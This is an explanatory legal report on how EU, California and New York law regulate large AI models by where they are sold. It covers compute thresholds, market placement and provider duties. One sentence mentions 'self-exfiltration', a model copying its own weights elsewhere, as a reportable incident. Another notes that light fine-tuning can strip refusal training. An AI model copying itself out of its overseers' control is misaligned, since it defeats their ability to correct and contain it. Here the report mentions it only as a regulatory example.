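# Regulating AI models by where they are sold, not where they are trained: EU, California and New York law

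## What can a government tie its rules for an AI model to?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many tasks, such as writing, translating, answering questions and producing software, and that other firms can build into their products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that regulate the companies behind the largest of these models. The companies' main duties are to document a model, assess the dangers it may pose and report serious incidents. Many of them train their models outside the territory of the government concerned, so each law must be tied to the developer by some other fact.

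The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers that supply general-purpose models in the Union. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists amendments of July 2026 that postponed the Act's separate rules for many "high-risk" systems and enlarged the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

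California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report dangerous incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

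### One model, several countries

To train a language model, a developer cuts an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and feeds them through a network of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre repeat this for weeks or months. The result is a list of adjusted numbers, called parameters or weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

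The developer can then offer the model through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send text over the internet to a server that holds the weights and receive an answer. The developer can also offer an app, which works the same way but adds a chat window. Or the developer can publish the weights for download, so anyone can run the model on their own machines.

An AI model's developer, the machines it is trained on and its customers can be in different countries. Suppose a company based in Singapore rents a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, trains a model there with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, and sells access to customers in Germany and New York. Which of these governments can regulate the model, and on what basis?

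### Training, establishment and market

A *place-of-training rule* applies when a model is trained on machines in the government's territory. If the Emirates required a licence for every training run above a certain size, the Singapore company would need one because the chips it trains on are there. A competitor that trained in Texas would not need one, even if it sold its model in Dubai.

A *place-of-establishment rule* applies to a developer because it is incorporated in the territory or run from it. The rule follows the company abroad, so Singapore could regulate the training run in the Emirates without claiming any authority over the data centre. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* gives the US foreign bribery statute as an example. It covers businesses that are organised under US law or have their principal place of business in the United States, wherever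 they pay the bribe.

A *market-based rule* applies because the developer offers its model in the territory, or because people use it there. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, whether they are based inside or outside it. Placing a model on the market roughly means supplying it there for the first time, whether for money or for free. Once the Singapore company signs up its German customers, the location of its head office and chips doesn't affect whether the Act applies.

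Legislatures can combine these triggers. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so either developing a model in New York or supplying it to New Yorkers would be enough. Article 2 of the AI Act has further triggers for AI *systems*, the finished products that contain models. One applies when the user is established in the Union, and another when a foreign system's output is used there.

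### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its power to make people obey them (jurisdiction to enforce). A third power, held by courts, is to apply the law to a case. Different rules of international law govern each power, as the Transnational Litigation Blog explains. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out the main distinction in its 1927 *Lotus* judgment. A state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission, but it has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad.

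The EU can oblige the Singapore company to keep records of how it trained the model. If the company refuses, EU officials have no right to enter the data centre in the Emirates and copy the files. They can act only against the company's sales in the Union and any money or staff it keeps there. The Emirati authorities can send police to the data centre, but this gives them control over the training run only while it is under way.

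"Can the EU regulate this model?" is therefore two questions, and being confident that the answer to one is yes doesn't help us much to answer the other.

### Conduct abroad and a link at home

The oldest ground for making rules is the territorial principle, under which each state governs what happens on its own territory and other states stay out. Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020) sets out the traditional view that a state has full powers at home and may regulate conduct abroad only in exceptional circumstances. Practice has moved far from this view. The American Society of Comparative Law's *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* (2025) describes laws that reach abroad as pervasive and often meant to protect local markets. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, customary international law now requires only a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates,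 and territory and nationality are two of the six accepted kinds of connection.

Rules based on where a model is trained rest on a government's authority over its territory, and rules based on where the developer is established rest on its authority over its nationals, so neither kind needs much defence. Rules based on where a model is sold are harder to classify, because the sale happens at home but much of what the government wants to influence happens abroad, such as the choice of training data, the safety tests and the protection of the weights against theft. Lawyers have two main ways to justify such rules.

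A government can rely on the *effects doctrine*, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect inside its territory. The doctrine comes up most often in competition law. American courts apply US antitrust law to price-fixing agreements made abroad if the parties meant to affect the United States and did so, for example by raising prices for American buyers. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar test in its 2017 *Intel* judgment. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU*, the test requires that an immediate and substantial effect in the Union be foreseeable.

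The effects doctrine could reach a developer that sells nothing in Germany but whose model criminals use to attack German hospitals. But it is poorly suited to precautionary rules, such as duties to test a model before release. These rules apply before any harm has happened, and perhaps none will, so a regulator relying on effects would have to argue about what harm was foreseeable and how large it would be, while a regulator relying on a sale would only have to show that the sale took place.

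The other justification is what the legal scholar Joanne Scott calls *territorial extension*. In Scott's sense, a law is extraterritorial if it binds people who have no relevant link with the territory. Under territorial extension, a law applies only because such a link exists, but whether someone has complied depends partly on what happened abroad. *Whither Territoriality* (Ryngaert 2015) takes up the idea and works through several EU examples.

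Aviation is the clearest example. An EU directive required airlines, European or not, to hold emission allowances for every flight that landed at or left an EU airport. The allowances had to cover the whole flight, including the part outside European airspace. US airlines challenged the directive, but in 2011 the Court of Justice upheld it on the ground that it applied only to aircraft physically in a member state, and so under the EU's full jurisdiction. The EU's timber rules work the same way. Anyone who places timber on the EU market must take care that it was felled legally under the law of the country where the tree grew.

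Under Scott's distinction, the AI Act's rules for models are a case of territorial extension, because supplying the model in Germany triggers duties that concern work done in Singapore and the Emirates. The aviation judgment is an imperfect fit, since aircraft physically land in the Union. If the Singapore company sells access through a programming interface, its weights may stay permanently on a server in the Emirates, and only text enters Germany. With no machine or file in the Union, the link has to be the act of supplying customers there, and the court's reasoning about aircraft on the runway doesn't by itself settle that case.

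Ryngaert worries more generally that if any contact with an important market is enough to bring a company's conduct elsewhere under that market's law, the strictest legislature will displace the laws of other states, some of which may have a stronger connection to the conduct. Territory would then no longer divide authority between states. Airlines can hardly choose not to fly to Europe, but how far this objection applies to AI depends on how much a developer would lose by staying out of the market. If the developer can bear the loss, a market-based rule is a condition of sale that it may decline, but if the loss would be ruinous, one legislature is in effect writing rules for the world.

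Legal safeguards and political pressure can limit how far such laws reach. Scott's *The new EU "extraterritoriality"* (2014) finds that EU laws with novel triggers of this sort, especially in financial regulation, usually contain "safety valves" against overreach. After strong protests from abroad, the EU suspended the aviation measure, which its own court had upheld, to wait for an international agreement. But customary international law has no rule for deciding which state takes priority when several have a valid claim, as the Transnational Litigation Blog points out. Singapore, the Emirates, the EU and New York could all regulate our imaginary company at once, and none would have to give way.

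### How large a model has to be

A connection to the territory is only half of the trigger in these laws. The other half is size, and all three measure size by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. For large language models of the common "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

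training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a plain explanation. Running a token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. For the Singapore company's model, assuming that it is dense, the estimate is

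6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Developers may also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 25,000 chips would take ninety days to perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Three thresholds matter for what follows:

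| Training compute above | Law | Legal result | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU AI Act (Commission guidelines) | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Above, 960 times over |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | Above, nearly ten times over |
| 10^26 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | "Frontier model" | Below, by 4% |

The EU's compute thresholds alone don't determine how a model is classified. The lowest threshold applies only to models that generate language, or that make images or video from text, and even for those it is only an indication that the model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it. At the 10^25 threshold, the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and therefore classes it as one "with systemic risk", but the developer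 may try to prove otherwise. The Commission can also decide to put a model below that threshold in the same class.

California and New York use a fixed threshold of 10^26, and the example, at 9.6 × 10^25, is just under it. The European Commission lets developers report an estimate that is accurate to within 30%, and a true figure 30% above the example's would be well past 10^26. The states' definitions contain no such margin. Both states require the developer to add the compute used for later work to that of the original training run. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts subsequent fine-tuning (further training on selected material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, and New York's wording is the same. The EU also counts the compute that a developer spends on generating artificial training text, unless that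 text is publicly accessible. The states' definitions don't mention this compute, so the same model can have different totals under EU and state law.

The Singapore company has 4 × 10^24 operations to spare. By the same formula, fine-tuning on about 1.7 trillion more tokens would use them up. Those operations would count whether the company ran them in the Emirates, Singapore or anywhere else.

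## When is a model placed on the EU market?

Training a model above one of the compute thresholds does not by itself make the Singapore company a provider under the AI Act. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies to providers that supply the Union market, "irrespective of whether" they are established in the Union, so everything turns on how the company supplies the model. Three definitions, which are in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*, make up the test:

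- *Placing on the market*, in Article 3(9), is the first making available of a model on the Union market.
- *Making available*, in Article 3(10), is the supply of a model in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, "for distribution or use on the Union market".
- A *provider*, in Article 3(3), is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

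The July 2026 amendments did not change any of this wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes other parts of Articles 2 and 3, such as the definition of a safety component, and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies.

### Supplying a model without sending it

A company that keeps its model's weights in the Emirates but lets German customers use the model through a programming interface is probably placing it on the EU market. Recital 97 of the Act, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, lists four ways of placing a model on the market: libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies. The company might argue that it supplies answers and not a model, but customers of a programming interface never receive the weights, so the legislature evidently regarded remote access as a form of supply.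 A recital is not binding, but this one fits the text of Article 3(10), which covers supply for "use" as well as for "distribution". A German customer that sends text to the server in the Emirates is using the model, even though it has no copy to distribute.

The model itself must still be supplied in the Union; use of its output there isn't enough. Suppose a consultancy in Texas runs the Singapore company's model and emails the resulting report to a client in Munich. Nobody has supplied the model to anyone in Munich. The Act applies to foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, which could cover the consultancy, but it has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. On the wording of Article 2, the email doesn't make the Singapore company the provider of a model on the Union market.

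Only the *first* supply of a model counts as placing it on the market, so it matters whether an updated model is a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and whatever the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model (paragraph 23). Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this covers the provider's own fine-tuning, however much compute it takes. If the Singapore company improves its model every month, it places one model on the market and must keep that model's documentation up to date, but a successor trained from scratch is a second model.

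### Free models, research models and other people's machines

A model can be placed on the EU market without being sold. A free chatbot counts, and so do weights that a company gives away. But the supply must be part of a commercial activity, a term Article 3 doesn't define. The Commission gives a hint in explaining its threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models. Its draft had used several smaller models as examples, but the Commission dropped them because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A university that publishes a model alongside a scientific article therefore has a fair argument that it is outside the Act. That argument isn't available to a company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid services. A non-profit laboratory with corporate sponsors is somewhere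 between the two, and the guidelines don't settle its position.

The words "develops a model, or has one developed" and "under its own name or trademark" identify one responsible body when several are involved. Paragraph 51 of the guidelines gives examples. If company A pays company B to develop a model and then places it on the market itself, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it uploads its own model to a repository that C runs. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. In the running example, the owner of the Emirati data centre isn't a provider, because it rented out machines and put no model on the market.

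### The Commission's examples

Paragraph 53 of the guidelines lists ways a developer can place a model on the market. The developer can give customers a copy of the model by including it in a software library, uploading it to a public repository for download, handing over a physical copy, or installing it on the customer's own machines. It can also give them access, normally without a copy, through a programming interface, a cloud computing service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. The list ends with certain uses inside the developer's own company, which raise separate questions about models that nobody outside has received.

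Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first uses any of these routes in the Union. The route still affects what the company can do afterwards, because it can cut off a programming interface within minutes but can't take back copies of a model that people have downloaded.

Under the Act, a chatbot is an AI *system*, not a model. But according to Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes the system available on the market, the model counts as placed on the market too. The Singapore company therefore can't avoid the rules for models by offering Europeans only a finished app.

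The guidelines that give these examples are not binding, according to paragraph 9, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will nevertheless base its enforcement on them, so they are a good guide to what the AI Office will allege against a company but a weaker guide to whether the Office would win in court. The 2025 text appears to be current. The publication page of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, which might suggest a revised edition, but the threshold it describes is the same 10^23.

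### A website that the whole world can open

Several of the examples include the phrase "on the Union market", which gives little guidance on a repository that anyone online can reach. Paragraph 54 refers readers for guidance to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook on the law for goods such as toys, machines and medical devices.

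The handbook follows a rule in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. A product offered for sale online counts as made available on the Union market if the seller targets the offer at end users in the Union. According to slides from DG GROW (2024), the Commission department responsible for the internal market and industry, authorities decide this case by case, looking at whether the seller delivers to the EU, accepts payment from customers there and uses EU languages. It is not enough that people in the member states can open the website.

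If the Singapore company quotes prices in euros, publishes its manuals in German and accepts German bank cards, it is clearly targeting the EU. Because the rule applies to offers, the company may have made the model available on the day it opened registration to Germans, before any had signed up.

Suppose instead that the company advertises only in Asia, in English, and charges in Singapore dollars, and that an engineer in Hamburg finds the site and subscribes. English is an official language of the EU, the company accepted her payment, and the service works in Hamburg, but the company did nothing to attract her. One such customer is weak evidence of targeting, but a few thousand, billed every month at European addresses, would be hard to dismiss. A company that wants to be safe can refuse European billing addresses.

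Free weights in a public repository fit the test badly, because its factors come from the trade in shipped goods. Nothing is shipped or paid for, and the documentation will be in English whether the developer is targeting Europe or Japan. The developer could argue that the Blue Guide requires more than accessibility, and that the words "on the Union market" in the Commission's repository example would be pointless if every upload qualified. The Commission could reply that offering a file to everyone includes offering it to Europeans, and that recital 97 lists direct download without any further condition.

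The Commission's reading is more likely to be enforced, since a developer could exclude the EU by adding one sentence to the licence. But its legal basis isn't firm. The AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems but has no matching provision for models. The targeting test therefore applies to models only because non-binding guidelines refer to a non-binding handbook. In *EU's new Blue Guide*, the law firm Noerr criticises the Commission for using such guidance to stretch legal definitions beyond their wording.

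### When another firm builds the model into its product

Many models reach their users inside somebody else's software. Suppose a firm in Munich licenses the Singapore company's model and builds it into a tool for reviewing contracts. Under paragraph 57 of the guidelines, the Singapore company is the model's provider and has placed it on the Union market by supplying it to the Munich firm. This follows easily from the definitions, because the Munich firm is a customer in the Union. The Munich firm may be the provider of the AI system, and would then have whatever duties the Act attaches to such systems.

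Now suppose the customer is in São Paulo, builds the same tool there, and starts selling it in France a year later. The Singapore company has had no dealings with anyone in Europe. Under paragraph 58, the Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market once the tool goes on sale in France, so that every general-purpose model in use in the Union has to meet the Act's requirements. Under paragraph 59, the Singapore company is the provider of that model unless it has ruled out the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". To do this, it must have barred others from distributing or using the model there, and from building it into products meant for the Union. If it has, the São Paulo firm becomes the provider of the model as well as of the tool.

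By default, the Commission treats a developer whose model reaches the EU inside another firm's product as being on the Union market unless the developer has clearly ruled that market out. This reverses the default for online sales, where a web shop is outside the market until it shows some interest in European customers. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, its contact for the regulator, *before* placing a model on the market. A non-EU developer whose contracts don't mention Europe could therefore be in breach on the day another firm launches a product containing its model in France, even if it had never heard of the launch.

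### Does the exclusion rule follow from the Act?

It helps to take paragraph 59 in pieces, because the case for each is different.

A developer that has excluded the EU should not be the provider. This follows from the definition in Article 3(10), which the Commission cites in a footnote. That definition requires supply "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a developer that forbids distribution and use in the EU has not supplied its model for either.

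It is less clear that a developer that stayed silent should count as the provider. A licence without territorial limits permits sales in France, so the developer arguably supplied the model for distribution everywhere, including the Union. But "for" can also mean purpose, and a developer that never thought about Europe did not have the purpose of distributing the model there. I expect the Commission's reading to prevail where the developer knew that its customer exported to Europe, and to be harder to defend where the developer had no reason to suspect this.

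The weakest part is treating the firm that built the product as the model's provider. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed. The São Paulo firm licensed a finished model, so it did neither. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as the provider of an AI *system* that integrates a model, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under a contract. This definition implies that a firm can build another company's model into its system without becoming the model's provider.

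The legislature wrote rules where it wanted responsibility to move along the supply chain, but these cover AI systems, and the Act has no comparable rules for models. It defines an "importer" as someone in the Union who places a foreign company's AI system on the market. Under Article 25, the provider's duties for a high-risk AI system can pass to another firm in certain circumstances. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, and the amendments of July 2026 specify that this includes sharing documentation and known limitations and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

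The Commission can argue from the law's purpose. If a developer could exclude the EU, and a firm elsewhere could then sell Europeans a product containing the model, nobody would have to document the model or assess its risks. According to recital 97, the rules for models should also apply when the models are part of a system, and those rules achieve nothing if the model has no provider. The Court of Justice often reads EU laws in the light of their aims, so the Commission might win. But it would be asking the court to fill a gap with a duty that the definitions don't contain, in a case where the Commission can impose a fine.

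### Could a small firm carry these duties?

If the rule holds, the São Paulo firm takes on duties that concern work it had no part in. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider's technical documentation must describe the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

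A firm with access through a programming interface knows none of this. It can test how the model answers and describe what its own tool is for, but it can't summarise 40 trillion tokens it has never seen or decide which websites a crawler should have skipped two years earlier. Because the Singapore company's model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the firm would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on, which is in the Emirates and belongs to someone else.

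The firm would be somewhat better off with downloaded weights, because it could run its own evaluations and protect its own copy, but it would still lack the training data.

So the firm could comply only with the developer's help, and a developer that has shut out the EU has no reason to help. The firm's French sales would often also breach its licence. The rule would mostly deter firms from bringing excluded models into the EU, and a small firm would do better to switch to a model whose developer accepts the provider's role. The Commission may want this outcome, but the rule would produce very little documentation about the excluded models themselves.

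The guidelines don't prescribe a form for the exclusion. A licence clause that names the EU and forbids sales of products there would seem clear and unequivocal. The guidelines don't address whether such a clause still protects a developer that keeps answering thousands of requests it can see come from European addresses, but the Commission seems unlikely to accept that. Some developers have excluded the EU in practice, and this report discusses the effect later.

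### When does modifying a model make someone a provider?

A firm may also change the model before selling it. Recital 97 mentions that others may modify or fine-tune models into new models, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. In paragraph 62 of the guidelines, the Commission answers that the modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63 adds a numerical indicator, which is that the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. (Elsewhere the guidelines refer to this threshold as being in paragraph 60, which is a slip in the numbering.)

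The threshold for the Singapore company's model is a third of 9.6 × 10^25, or 3.2 × 10^25 operations. At six operations per parameter per token, a firm would have to train all 400 billion parameters on about 13.3 trillion more tokens to reach it. If the Munich firm fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of contracts and court judgments, it uses 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about one thirteen-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

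Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, paragraph 64 substitutes a fixed number. This is a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The difference can be large:

| Original model | A third of its real training compute | Threshold if the modifier can't find it out |
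|---|---|---|
| The Singapore company's, at 9.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A smaller one without systemic risk, at 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For the smaller model, the threshold falls by a factor of fifty because the developer has kept the original training compute secret, which the modifier cannot control. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identifies unknown original compute as a difficulty in applying the rule. A firm planning a large modification has good reason to ask the developer for the figure in writing.

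The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have needlessly burdened those who modify large models. But the amount of compute used is an uncertain guide to danger. If a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, a small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of that training. Under paragraph 62, such a change could make the modifier a provider, since it may significantly alter the systemic risk and the one-third figure is only an indication. In its FAQ, however, the Commission tells firms that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" the modification exceeds one third. A firm that had removed the safeguards using less compute than that would cite this sentence in its defence.

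The one-third rule applies only to firms other than the original provider, and it isn't always obvious which company modified the model. If the Munich firm uploads its contracts and the fine-tuning runs on the Singapore company's servers, the Munich firm never handles the weights. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the Singapore company as the modifier.

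When a company modifies a model enough to become the provider of the modified version, recital 109 limits its duties to the modification, so it documents what it changed and summarises the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. Paragraph 59 does not limit the São Paulo firm's duties in this way. Under the current guidelines, a company that sold a product containing an excluded model would have to document all 40 trillion training tokens even if it had changed nothing, whereas a company that retrained the model on 14 trillion tokens would have to document only those.

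## What must a developer do in the EU if it trained its model abroad?

The AI Act has no separate rules for models trained outside the Union. If a Singapore company trains a model in a rented data centre in the Emirates and supplies it to German customers, it has the same duties as a developer that trained its model in Bavaria. Developers established outside the Union have one extra duty, to appoint a representative in the Union. A Paris company that rented the same data centre wouldn't need one.

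Articles 53 and 54 apply to providers of all general-purpose models, with exceptions for some open-source releases. Articles 52 and 55 add duties for models with systemic risk. The Singapore company's model was trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so all four articles apply.

### What every provider must do

Article 53(1) lists four duties, which the amendments of July 2026 left as they were, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

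- *Technical documentation.* The provider must keep an up-to-date file on the model, its training and testing, and its results in evaluations. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it.
- *Information for downstream firms.* A firm that wants to build the model into its product must get enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet its own duties under the Act. The provider may protect its trade secrets.
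- *A copyright policy.* The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover how the provider detects and respects a rightholder's refusal to have its works mined for data.
- *A public summary of training content.* The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary, using the AI Office's template.

Only the summary has to be public. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval before launch, and it has to give the technical file to an authority only if asked.

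Much of that file concerns work done before the model reached Europe. Annex XI of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the provider to record where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data and how long training took. The file must also give the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Singapore company rents its machines, and if their owner won't share the electricity readings, the company may estimate consumption from the computing resources it used.

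A provider can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice that the AI Office has assessed as adequate. A provider that doesn't follow such a code must show the European Commission how it complies by other means, and can expect more requests for information.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the Union must give its authorised representative a written mandate. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answer the AI Office's requests. It must also end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, and tell the AI Office why. The Singapore company therefore needs a representative that understands the documentation, not just a mailing address in the Union. A careful representative will want to see the documentation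 before signing the mandate.

### Open-source and older models

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms, and those from outside the Union don't have to appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission says these two duties remain because publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

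The exemption has three conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. A licence that allows only research use does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to pay once they pass a certain number of users. The European Commission also counts it as charging if the developer offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. The developer may still sell optional support and place proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

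A licence that bans use in the Union probably isn't open-source in this sense, because it restricts use. That doesn't matter if the ban keeps the developer outside the Act. But if the Commission finds the ban unclear and treats the developer as a provider, the developer would have all of a provider's duties, including those from which a less restrictive licence would have exempted it.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the Singapore company can't use it. Even if the company released its weights under the most permissive licence, it would still need a representative and a technical file.

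Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline to models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and treats a provider's later changes as part of the same model. A company that released a model in June 2025 and has fine-tuned it every month since therefore seems to keep the later deadline for all its versions. A competitor that trained a similar model from scratch in autumn 2025 had to comply at launch. Providers of the older models don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the public summary.

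### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

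A risk counts only if it is "at Union level", but its cause may lie outside the Union. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If someone stole the weights from the Emirati data centre and used them to attack hospitals in Germany, poor security in the Gulf would have caused harm in the Union. The Singapore company doesn't own the building, so it would have to negotiate security terms with the owner, such as who may enter the server rooms.

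An incident can be reportable even if nobody outside the company has used the model. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and its examples include the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to another machine. For other incidents, the Commission uses the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, which includes deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

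### Notice before training ends

The duty that can arise earliest is notification. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of it becoming known that the model *will* meet it. One reason for the second trigger, according to Recital 112, is that developers reserve computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will pass 10^25 operations. The European Commission concludes that providers should estimate the total number of operations before they start the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its computing use in case the plan changes.

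The Singapore company would send a short notification that reports its estimate to two significant figures, 9.6 × 10^25, and explains how it reached that figure. It could also argue that its model, exceptionally, has no systemic risk, but it would have to prove this, and its duties would continue in the meantime. The European Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class, because it sees them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there was none. It also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which counts against the Singapore company.

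Suppose the Singapore company settles its plan and books the chips on 1 March 2027, intending to sell in Germany. Pre-training starts on 1 April and takes ninety days, and German customers get access on 1 September. At a steady pace, the run would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after about nine and a half days, on 10 April. Even if the company ignored its plan and waited until the run passed the threshold, it would still have to notify by 24 April, with about 66 days of training left.

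| Duty | On the Commission's reading | If a developer has no duties until launch |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | By 15 March | By 15 September at the latest |
| Assess and reduce risks, protect the model, report incidents (Article 55) | From 1 April | From 1 September |
| Apply the copyright policy (Article 53) | From 1 April at the latest | From 1 September |
| Appoint a representative (Article 54) | Before 1 September | Before 1 September |
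| Have the documentation and public summary ready (Article 53) | By 1 September | By 1 September |

The 1 April dates come from the European Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Under recitals 114 and 115, risk management and security should cover the "entire" lifecycle, so the Commission expects both from the first day of the run. This reading helps settle which updates belong to the same model, but it also extends European duties to five months in which the Singapore company has no European customers.

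### Can a company have a provider's duties before it is a provider?

The right-hand column of the table follows from the objection that Article 52 cannot impose duties on the Singapore company in March. Article 52 addresses "the relevant provider", and the company becomes a provider under Article 3(3) only when it places its model on the market in September. The Act also excludes research and development that precedes a model's release, which would make duties in March even odder.

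However, Article 54 requires providers to appoint a representative before they place a model on the market. Under the strict definition, nobody could comply in time, because a company becomes a provider only when it places the model on the market. The legislature must therefore have used "provider" in Article 54 to include a company that is about to become one, and it may have done the same in Article 52. The phrase "will be met" in Article 52 supports this reading, as does recital 112, which explains that early notice helps the AI Office anticipate which models are coming to the market. According to the recital, this matters most for open-source releases, because problems are harder to fix after release.

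The European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), argue that many of the duties concern the development of models intended for the market, even though the Act generally excludes research and development. In later guidelines, the Commission expected notice within two weeks from companies that, on 2 August 2025, were only planning to train a model with systemic risk "with a view to" placing it on the market.

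The qualification "with a view to" carries a lot of weight, because it makes the early duties depend on what a company intends. There are three cases to consider:

- *The company plans to sell in Germany and does.* In September it becomes a provider beyond doubt, and the Commission can ask why no notice arrived in March. This is where the Commission's reading is most convincing. The company knew its plans and its computing budget, and it now wants the benefit of the market.
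- *The company trains for Asia and decides in August to sell in Germany.* In March it had no European plans, so it is hard to see how it could have owed a notification then. The sensible date is the day of the decision, which would give it two weeks from August.
- *The company plans to sell in Germany, trains the model and never releases it.* It never meets the definition in Article 3(3), at least if it also makes no internal use of the model that counts as placing it on the market. A fine for missing the March deadline would punish a company for breaking a provider's duty when it never became a provider.

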